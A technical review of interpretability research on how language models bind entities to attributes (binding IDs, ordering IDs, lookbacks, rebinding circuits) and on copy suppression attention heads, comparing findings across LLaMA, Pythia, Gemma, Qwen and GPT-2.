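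$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\left[Z_{A_1}(c) - Z_{A_0}(c')\right]$$

Each sample is the activation of the second country in a prompt $c$ minus the activation of the first country in another prompt $c'$. The countries are chosen at random, so averaging over 500 samples cancels their content and leaves the difference between the labels. The same procedure on names gives $\Delta_E(1)$.

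Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activation for "France" and subtracting it from the activation for "Thailand" should switch the two countries' labels. The model should then answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. The table shows accuracy relative to the original text, so a complete switch scores 0.

| Intervention in LLaMA-30B | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
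| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Switch the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Switch the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Switch both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

If the intervention had merely erased the pairing, accuracy would have dropped to about 0.5, the rate for guessing between two countries. Switching both sets of labels is an even better check. The two switches cancelled out, as label switches should, whereas two damaging interventions should do more harm than one.

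Switching the labels also affects answers that require further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65B, the prompt adds facts, such as "the person living in Paris likes tan", and then asks for Alice's favourite colour. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two names without intervention, between 0.24 and 0.28 after switching one set of labels, and 0.71 and 0.77 after switching both. The low figures are about what we would expect if the switch worked every time and the model kept making its usual errors.

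Binding IDs also seem to lie on a continuous scale. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same ID, so the model could only guess, and then added various combinations of the difference vectors. The model could tell the pairs apart again once the new IDs were far enough from each other, even when the combination matched none of the IDs it normally uses.

These results do not show how the label on a name relates to the label on its country, because the method yields only differences between labels of the same type. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied this relation in Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They looked for a matrix $H$ for which $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They moved the labels of two pairs to their midpoint, so that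 the model had no basis for matching names to countries, and then calculated which joint changes to a name and a country would restore the right answer. They derived the resulting subspace from prompts with two people, but swapping activations within it also switched pairs in prompts with three.

### Other tasks, and one that works differently

If the labels are general-purpose, vectors estimated on one task should work on another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B on prompts with three people and three countries. They removed the differences between the labels, which reduced accuracy to around chance, and then added difference vectors from various tasks.

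| Source of the vectors | What the prompts contain | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | one sentence for each person and country | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | all the names, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | people and the food they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | people and short biographies | 0.47 |
| None, or random vectors | | 0.30–0.31 |
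| Chance | | 0.33 |

The PARALLEL result is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that the vectors only mark which sentence a word is in. The low score for BIOS is hard to interpret because its attributes are usually a whole sentence long, while the method changes the activation of a single attribute token. Feng and Steinhardt therefore didn't expect the method to work for attributes in that task.

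The paper's appendix describes a task that doesn't use binding IDs. The prompt gives two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model should reply with the letter of the right option. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with the letters swapped, then copied the activations at the end of the option text ("ative" in "Negative" and the space after it) into the run on the original prompt. The model's answers switched almost completely.

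Binding IDs can't explain this. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its content and label are the same, and the copy should have changed nothing. The activation at "ative" must therefore contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, and it resembles the solution in which the model copies "Alice" into the activation for "France". They don't explain why the model uses it here. The reason can't just be that the letter comes first and is available to copy, because "Alice" also comes before "France".

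The exception comes from a different model as well as a different task. LLaMA-30B couldn't do the multiple-choice task, so the researchers used Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model. Fine-tuning could have changed the mechanism, but later work found binding vectors in Tulu-2-13B, a similarly tuned model, so the task is the likelier cause. A new model family could therefore use the same mechanism on the capitals task and still solve another binding task in a different way.

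### What carried over to Pythia

To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt estimated difference vectors separately for each one and used prompts with three pairs. They shifted the labels in a cycle, so that each name should go with another name's country, and counted how often the models' answers matched the new pairs. The intervention worked in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, and worked better in larger ones. They left out LLaMA-65B because of the compute it required.

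Feng and Steinhardt take the improvement with size as a sign that larger models can be easier to interpret, but the smallest models may be unable to do the task. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that assign tasks to entities, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity. With only one pair to remember, Pythia-70M got 7% right, where chance was 4%.

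*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), by the same researchers, used linear classifiers, known as probes, to read the right answer from a middle layer of Pythia models. With six pairs in the prompt, probe accuracy ended at or barely above chance (one in six) for the 160M and 410M models, but reached 0.65 to 0.71 at 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B. This doesn't replicate the label switch, because the task is different and a probe shows only that information is present. It does suggest that the smallest Pythia models are a poor place to look for binding IDs.

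Better-defined labels don't necessarily let a model track more pairs. In the capacity study, recall fell more than halfway to chance at 3 pairs in the 410M-parameter Pythia model, 4 in the 1.4B model, 6 in the 2.8B model, and 4 in both the 6.9B and 12B models. These thresholds are coarse, though, and a finer measurement on 12 models of up to 3B parameters from several families found that capacity grew with size.

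Each large enough Pythia model has difference vectors of the predicted kind, and shifting the labels changes the answers as predicted. These results support the mechanism's existence and causal role, but they cover less of the original account than the phrase "the same mechanism" suggests.

The replication covers only some of the internal details. Shifting the labels worked in both families, which supports the additive formula, but Feng and Steinhardt report the swapping and moving tests, the transfer between tasks and the continuous scale only for LLaMA. They didn't identify the components that write or compare the labels, but they speculated that certain attention heads do the comparing. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) later tested this idea in a Gemma model. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* traced the lookup of variables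 in arithmetic problems to nine heads, but only in LLaMA-13B.

Every label switch changed all the layers at once, so the experiments provide no evidence about which layer the labels first appear in. They could appear a quarter of the way up in one family and halfway up in the other, and the results would be the same.

### The convergence conjecture

Feng and Steinhardt end with an explicit speculation about why large models in two families they call unrelated learned the same strategy. They suggest that the nature of human language and the built-in tendencies of language models may lead to a few core representations, regardless of the exact training data or model settings. If so, researchers could study any sufficiently large model to learn about the others.

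Two families are a small sample for such a broad claim, especially since one team tested both with the same prompts. LLaMA and Pythia also share the basic transformer design, rotary position encoding and some of their training text, so finding the same mechanism in both is weaker evidence that it is general. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later described a more complicated mixture of binding mechanisms in newer families.

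Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens to find out what produces binding IDs. Each sequence has two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, and the model has to output the matching attribute. They estimated an average vector at the final token for each pair and swapped one for the other. The answer switched every time, both in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and in a network made only of MLP layers, with no attention.

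The training data mattered much more. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, drives the mechanism. If so, binding IDs should appear in many architectures, as the conjecture predicts, but the overlap in training text would also further weaken the case for treating LLaMA and Pythia as independent.

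Li and Webb's result is weaker evidence for abstract labels than the 100% switch rates suggest. The two pairs always occupy the same four positions, so the vector they swapped could just encode the answer's position, second or fourth. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations around in LLaMA to rule out this kind of explanation, but Li and Webb report no such test for their models.

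## Entity binding in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen

Feng and Steinhardt tested binding IDs in Pythia and the original LLaMA, mostly on prompts with two or three pairs. Later studies used newer families, longer lists, and prompts in which the pairs change. They found some kind of binding label in every family tested, but these labels explain much less of the models' behavior on longer lists.

### Ordering IDs

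*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* argues that a label records an entity's place in a sequence, such as first, second or third. The paper calls this record an ordering ID.

Researchers gave Llama 2 7B prompts that listed seven objects in boxes, starting with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with "Box Z contains the". They took the activation at the box's letter in the final sentence of each prompt and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations vary most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8, the activations lined up along a single direction in the order the boxes were listed, regardless of their letters.

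Pushing the activation for the first box along this direction changes the answer. In one prompt, the objects are coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Six pushes of increasing size made the model answer "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat" for Box Z instead of "coffee". The answers follow the order of the list, but "map" repeats and "coat" is skipped because each position covers a range of values and equal steps don't always land one range further along.

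The third box also comes later in the text than the first, so the direction could be measuring distance from the start. To test this, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every box without changing the order. Values along the direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length. The direction also appeared in prompts that mentioned scattered objects and boxes but didn't say that anything was inside anything else. So it seems to track order in general, and the model then uses it for binding.

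Pushing along the corresponding direction also changed the answers of Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a fine-tuned model called Float-7B. This shows that the direction exists and affects answers in three model families. The researchers changed only the box's letter in the question, so the results don't show how a model attaches ordering IDs while it reads the list.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced ordering IDs from the text to the answer. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds.

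In a pattern called a lookback, the model puts two copies of the same reference information at different tokens. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, reaches the token where the model has to answer. Attention heads turn the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the heads attend to the earlier token and bring the information stored there to the answer token.

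The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question. The activation at "beer" contains an address, made up of the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle, and the beer's own ordering ID, "first drink". A question about Bob and the bottle produces pointers that match this address, so the model retrieves "first drink". That ID then serves as a pointer back to the word "beer".

The researchers tested for this intermediate step by copying activations between stories. Suppose the right answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in another. They copied the activation at the final token from the other story into the original one. If that activation contained the word itself, the model would answer "tea". If it contained "first drink", the model would answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is wrong for both stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct,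 copying at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer" and copying after layer 56 produced "tea", so the model looks up the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

Prakash and colleagues report the same sequence of steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In these two models they only swapped whole activations, because the finer tests on subspaces would have needed too much compute. The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Of the 15 models they considered, only these two and one other answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without statements about who could see whom. Gemma 3 27B scored 39% and 53%, so the study provides no evidence about lookbacks in Gemma.

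Directions found on one dataset do not always work on another, even within the same model. On stories from the existing BigToM benchmark, Llama-3-70B performed the same steps at similar layers but in different subspaces.

### Three ways to find an answer in a long list

Order alone is not enough to bind entities when there are 20 groups of them instead of two or three. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes two other mechanisms that models use alongside order, and a way to distinguish all three with a single patch.

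In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then depends on what that activation contains.

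| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair that includes Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions that give the later word and ask for the earlier one, such as "Who loves tea?" Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and "Tim" comes before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea for the model to search for. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and follows it back when the question mentions tea.

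A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so the researchers changed the second prompt to one whose answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. After the patch, the model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later. The activation at the earlier layer must therefore have contained something that works only if its target is in the text.

The tests covered nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from Gemma 2, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten. The results were much the same throughout. The positional mechanism determines the answer when it points to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounts for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and many of the other answers come from groups near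 the indicated position. The lexical mechanism contributes most when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributes most when the answer comes first.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

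Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are fitted weights. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also gives some weight to neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The other two terms each raise the score of exactly one group.

On a task about musicians, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B have an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper's claim of 95% agreement refers to this similarity, not to how often an answer is right. Predicting only the group at $i_P$ scores 0.44, worse than giving all 20 groups the same probability (0.50).

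That comparison slightly understates how well the positional account does, because it treats position as exact. With the bell curve alone, the score is between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asks for. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, it is between 0.78 and 0.86. The lexical and reflexive terms are still needed to get above 0.9, but a good part of the improvement comes from letting position be imprecise.

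The formula fits both Gemma and Qwen, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each model, though, and the mixture of mechanisms differs. Gemma 2 2B relies more on the reflexive mechanism than Qwen2.5-7B does. When the answer comes first in its group, dropping the reflexive term lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

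Feng and Steinhardt tested binding IDs in the conditions where a label for order works best, because in a list of two pairs, each pair is either first or last. The researchers varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that the positional mechanism got steadily worse in the middle as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists with filler to match the longest hardly changed the pattern, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

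The results also cast doubt on Feng and Steinhardt's additive formula, because the lexical mechanism requires the activation at "France" to contain information about "Alice" too. Their swaps between prompts seemed to rule this out. Perhaps the lexical signal was too weak to matter with so few pairs, or LLaMA lacks it. Repeating the original swaps in LLaMA with 20 pairs would show which explanation is right.

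### The mixture depends on position encoding

All nine of those models apply rotary position encoding in the same way in every layer, and many newer models don't. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of patch on 22 models, which they group into eight families (five, if all the Gemma and Qwen generations count as one family each). In 13 models the encoding is uniform, and in the other nine it varies between layers. They compare the models by a ratio:

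$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

where $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of answers that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms predict.

The two groups don't overlap, but the gap between them is small. The lowest ratio among the uniform models is 0.59, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the highest among the varied ones is 0.53, for Cohere's Command R7B. The positional mechanism's share of the classified answers ranges from 22% in Gemma 4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. Gemma 2 falls on the positional side of the gap and Gemma 3 and 4 fall on the other, so a model's family isn't enough to predict its mixture of mechanisms.

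To look for the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter models with the same training settings but different attention and position encoding. The ratio was 0.30 in the model with rotary encoding and full attention in every layer. It was 0.40 in the model where half the layers attended only to the nearest 128 tokens, and 0.14 in the model that also had no rotary encoding in its full-attention layers. Results were similar after further training on longer texts, except that restricting attention no longer made a difference.

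This experiment fits Command R7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which both leave out rotary encoding in some layers. It doesn't explain Gemma 3, which has rotary encoding in every layer but uses different rotation speeds for nearby and distant attention. The experiment also covers only one task, which is rather unusual because even the fully rotary model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism.

### Pairs that change

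In ordinary text, which things belong together can change from one sentence to the next. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* uses prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Each prompt then has an instruction to swap the items in Boxes R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

The researchers find that models keep the original labels and apply the swap when they answer, rather than updating their record as soon as they read the swap instruction. Box R has label 0 and the swap turns 0 into 1, so the model retrieves the sock, which had label 1 in the original list. Patching the final colon, where the model answers, strongly affected the answers about all three boxes. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction mainly affected one box, but it should have affected all three if the model had already updated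 its record.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion using prompts about adding, removing and moving objects. The models they tested gathered the relevant information at the last token instead of updating a record step by step. The models handled removal with a general suppression tag, which led to predictable mistakes.

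The rebinding study used path patching to find the heads responsible for the swap, working backwards from the answer in five stages. It then dropped the heads that contributed least and tested the remaining circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average. In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89. The full model scored 1.00, and random sets of 38 heads scored 0.34, about the rate for guessing among three objects.

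| Model | Heads in circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Shift queries | Shift keys | Shift both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

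The last three columns concern the dereferencer heads, which determine at the final colon which label to attend to. The researchers replaced these heads' attention pattern with the one from a prompt that required the object with label 0. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the logit of "rabbit", which has label 0 in the original prompt, by 6.79. The logit of "egg", an object that appears only in the other prompt, rose by 0.26. These heads therefore control where the model attends more than what it copies.

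If they do this by matching a label in the query to a label in the keys, then shifting either label should redirect attention to another pair, and shifting both should cancel out. The numbers in the table measure how far attention moved towards the other pair, on a logarithmic scale. Random shifts gave values between −0.28 and 0.17. Gemma 2 9B behaves as predicted. In both Llama models, shifting the keys redirects attention, but shifting the queries has almost no effect, and shifting both doesn't cancel out. The researchers conclude that the binding signal is in both queries and keys in Gemma but mainly in keys in Llama.

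The Gemma half of this contrast depends largely on one model, because the shifts in Gemma 3 12B are about a tenth as large as in Gemma 2 9B. The Llama half is also uncertain, because the direction that the researchers estimated for Llama's queries may have missed binding information that the queries probably do carry. Moving a key along some direction changes the attention score only if the query has a component in that direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) analyses queries and keys jointly and reports binding subspaces in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

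The names of the head groups are limited evidence of a shared circuit. The five roles come from an earlier study of unchanging pairs, and the search used the same five stages in every model, so it was bound to put some heads in each group before pruning. After pruning, the last group was empty in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B. The dereferencers' control over the model's attention is better evidence, and the researchers found it in every model except Llama 3.2 3B.

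### Labels for contexts instead of entities

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests Qwen2.5, Pythia and another family, Falcon3. The prompts give one object different properties in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. The model has to track which colour belongs to which context.

The researchers trained a small subspace to control which colour the model reports in hypothetical situations, then applied it unchanged to other types of context, such as beliefs, films and the past. On a scale from 0 (no better than a random subspace) to 1 (as good as in hypothetical situations), the subspace scored 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.7 in advance, and the Qwen and Falcon3 scores were above or below it depending on the random seed.

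The label that Steele and colleagues found distinguishes reality from the painting, and a direction they extracted at one object also worked at another. This does not replicate binding IDs, which distinguish the cup from the bowl, although the word "binding" appears in both.

Their companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), comes closer to the lookback account. In Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, one subspace holds a value, such as a colour, and a separate subspace at the question determines whether the model reports someone's belief or the truth. This second subspace may correspond to the pointer in a lookback, but the researchers say they would need a test on queries and keys to establish this.

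### What held at each level

Existence is the best supported of the four levels. Ordering directions appear in Llama, Qwen and Pythia, and all three retrieval mechanisms appear across models from five developers. But these are all open models, and the largest models may work differently. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a task that seems to require several bindings on a single token. The non-frontier models it tested struggle with this task, while newer frontier models can do it.

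The causal role also replicates, in that changing the information about order changes the answer in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all three families, order determines the answer for short lists but not in the middle of long ones.

The internal mechanism holds across model families only in outline. Models in several families store information at earlier tokens and retrieve it when they reach the question. But Prakash and colleagues tested the full chain of lookbacks, including subspaces, in only one model. The mixture of retrieval mechanisms changes with position encoding, and Gemma 2 9B and the Llama models respond differently to shifts in their queries.

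The depth of the rebinding circuits varies considerably between models. The median dereferencer head is in layer 28 of 42 (67% of the way up) in Gemma 2 9B, layer 16 of 32 (50%) in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 12 of 28 (43%) in Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma 3 12B, dereferencer heads are spread from layer 0 to layer 46 of 48, so their average depth would mean very little. Retrieval is more consistent in the two models Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-70B, where it starts about two-thirds of the way up (after layer 18 of 26 and in layers 52 to 56 of 80, respectively).

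## Copy suppression heads

A single attention head can perform copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues described one such head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, in more detail than almost any other component of a language model. There is much less evidence from other model families.

The phrase "All's fair in love and" shows the three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case a second "love".
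2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" because the model is about to predict it.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

The head doesn't need information about "war" to make it more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "love" raises the probability of every other candidate.

The same thing happens in ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, the suppressed token was one of the model's top ten predictions at that point, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

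### What the head writes and where it looks

Two further tests use only the model's weights. To find out what the head writes, the researchers calculated how it would change every logit if it attended to a single token and nothing else. They did this for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output weights, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The calculation includes the first MLP layer because later layers in GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens from its output. Deleting the original embeddings after that layer improves the model's predictions very slightly.

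The result is a square table with a column for each token the head could attend to and a row for each logit it could change. Each diagonal entry shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. The tokens the head suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of" and "the".

The calculation also predicts behaviour on real text fairly well. In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Sometimes the head suppresses a close variant even more, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons".

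A second table describes where the head looks:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the query and key weights. Each row now stands for a token the model might be predicting, and each column for a token in the text. The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72% of rows. For example, if the model is predicting only "love", no token in the vocabulary would attract more attention than "love".

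A head that attends to tokens similar to the current one might also score well on this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output (tied embeddings). The researchers checked this by building the queries from the current token instead of the predicted one. The diagonal entries then stood out much less, so the head seems to respond to predictions.

### Keeping only copy suppression

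The weight tests show that head 10.7 can suppress copying, but not how much else it does. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated everything except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit, and they replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages. The share of the head's effect that survives is

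$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities move from their original values. CSPA stands for copy suppression-preserving ablation, and MA for mean ablation, which replaces the head's entire direct output with its average. On OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, 76.9% of the effect survives.

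The 76.9% figure gives more weight to positions where the head has a large effect, so it doesn't measure how often the head suppresses copying. The figure also depends on the measure used. It is 82% for the average change in the model's loss (its prediction error), but 45% for the average size of that change regardless of direction.

Head 10.7 scores highest, but similar ablations preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so its score should not be compared with a baseline of zero. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% once they included related words and fitted an adjustment for every token. Something besides the prediction must help direct the head's attention, but they don't know what.

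### GPT-2 medium, Pythia and anti-induction

McDougall and colleagues ran the attention half of the weight test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that work most strongly against the correct name in the name task. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in a larger model, but that model is from the same family and also has tied embeddings.

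The evidence for copy suppression in Pythia is behavioural. After the sequence A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this effect on random tokens. An anti-induction head also attends to B but lowers its logit. Copy suppression would explain this, since B appears earlier in the text and is strongly predicted once the induction heads have raised its logit.

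McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several architectures, including GPT-2 and Pythia, for anti-induction on random tokens and for copy suppression on the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest on both. Random tokens have little in common with sentences about names, so these heads probably follow a general rule. However, the correlation excludes heads that suppress on one task and copy on the other, which would be counterexamples to such a rule. The Pythia heads were weaker than those in GPT-2.

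A head can have a negative score on one task without being a copy suppression head. In one of the Stanford GPT-2 models, a head lowers the logit of the correct name but attends equally to both names. A copy suppression head should attend more to the correct name, because the name mover heads promote that name.

A copy suppression head can also help with the task, as in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model already predicts both names strongly when these heads act, and that the heads lower the prediction for the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one. A search for heads that hurt performance would miss them.

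Tigges and colleagues also came closest to repeating the original ablation in another family. They applied it to Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and classed a head as copy suppressing if more than 10% of its effect survived the ablation. But many ordinary heads in GPT-2 small score above 50% on similar ablations, so a 10% cut-off could easily include heads that mainly do something else.

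### Why a model might learn to suppress copying

One of three theories McDougall and colleagues discuss for why these heads form is that they curb overconfidence. Raising a prediction's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss very little when the prediction is right and raises it by more when the prediction is wrong. Removing head 10.7's direct effect does turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this could be a side effect of another function.

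Another theory is that the heads correct excessive copying by early layers. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so those layers may learn to repeat words too readily.

The third theory is that tied embeddings lead to copy suppression. When a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, a token's embedding directly raises that token's own logit, so the model starts out biased toward predicting the current token again. A later head could learn to cancel this bias.

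Another possibility is that copy suppression heads help the model cope with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. If dropout can remove a copying head's output, it may be useful for a later head to counteract that output only when it is present.

Pythia helps test whether copy suppression heads depend on dropout or tied embeddings, because EleutherAI trained it without either. It still has heads that seem to suppress copying, so neither feature can be necessary. Either could still make the heads stronger, and the strongest examples that McDougall and colleagues found were all in models with tied embeddings. Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in its training data and layer design, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Training two small models that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings would be a much better test.

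### Suppression develops after copying in Pythia

If the crude-copying theory is right, suppression should appear with copying or after it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked performance on the name task during the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models temporarily prefer the wrong name, which appears twice in the prompt. Accuracy falls to between 29% and 36% after about 2 to 4 billion tokens, then recovers. In the 160M model, predictions on ordinary text keep improving throughout.

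Copying already does harm at the low point. In the 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 heads that favoured the wrong name and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.80. Without changing the prompt, they then changed which name these heads received from its first mention. The heads began to promote the substituted name, so they do copy names.

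The researchers identified the suppressing head in each fully trained model as the one whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead. They then traced that head back through training.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Relative depth | 67% | 50% | 69% |
| Attention to the wrong name's second mention, at the low point | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
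| The same, after training | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Direct push on the wrong name's logit, at the low point | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| The same, after training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Share of the gap closed by transplanting the trained head | 35% | 68% | 41% |

For the last row, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point. All three models then preferred the right name on average. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below 50% in the two smaller models, so the head must learn a new computation rather than just strengthen the old one.

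The order fits the crude-copying theory, but it doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also produce this order.

These heads meet only part of the original definition. They attend to a name in the text and lower its logit, and they have a clear causal role in the name task. But Dahiya and Blondin chose them for their effect on that one task, and don't report either of the vocabulary-wide weight tests or the ablation that keeps only copy suppression. The attention pattern also doesn't distinguish them from S-inhibition heads, which attend to the same second mention of the repeated name and steer the name movers away from that name.

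It would help to strengthen the model's prediction of a name and check whether the head then attends to that name more. McDougall and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by adding more of a name mover's output to the head's input, and the head's attention to the name increased. The Pythia heads are also lower in the network than head 10.7, which is 83% of the way up.

The study offers only partial support outside Pythia. In two Stanford GPT-2 models, the eventual suppressing head has almost no effect early in training and a large effect at the end. This is head 10.10 in one model and 10.7 in the other, which has the same number as the head in GPT-2 small only by coincidence. In OLMo-1B, replacing the whole residual stream at the second mention across several layers helped very slightly early in training and did great damage later, but this doesn't identify a suppressing head.

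### Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral

No published study appears to have applied the full weight test to a model from any of these four families. The 2024 survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes copy suppression heads as discovered in GPT-2 small, but it lists successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2.

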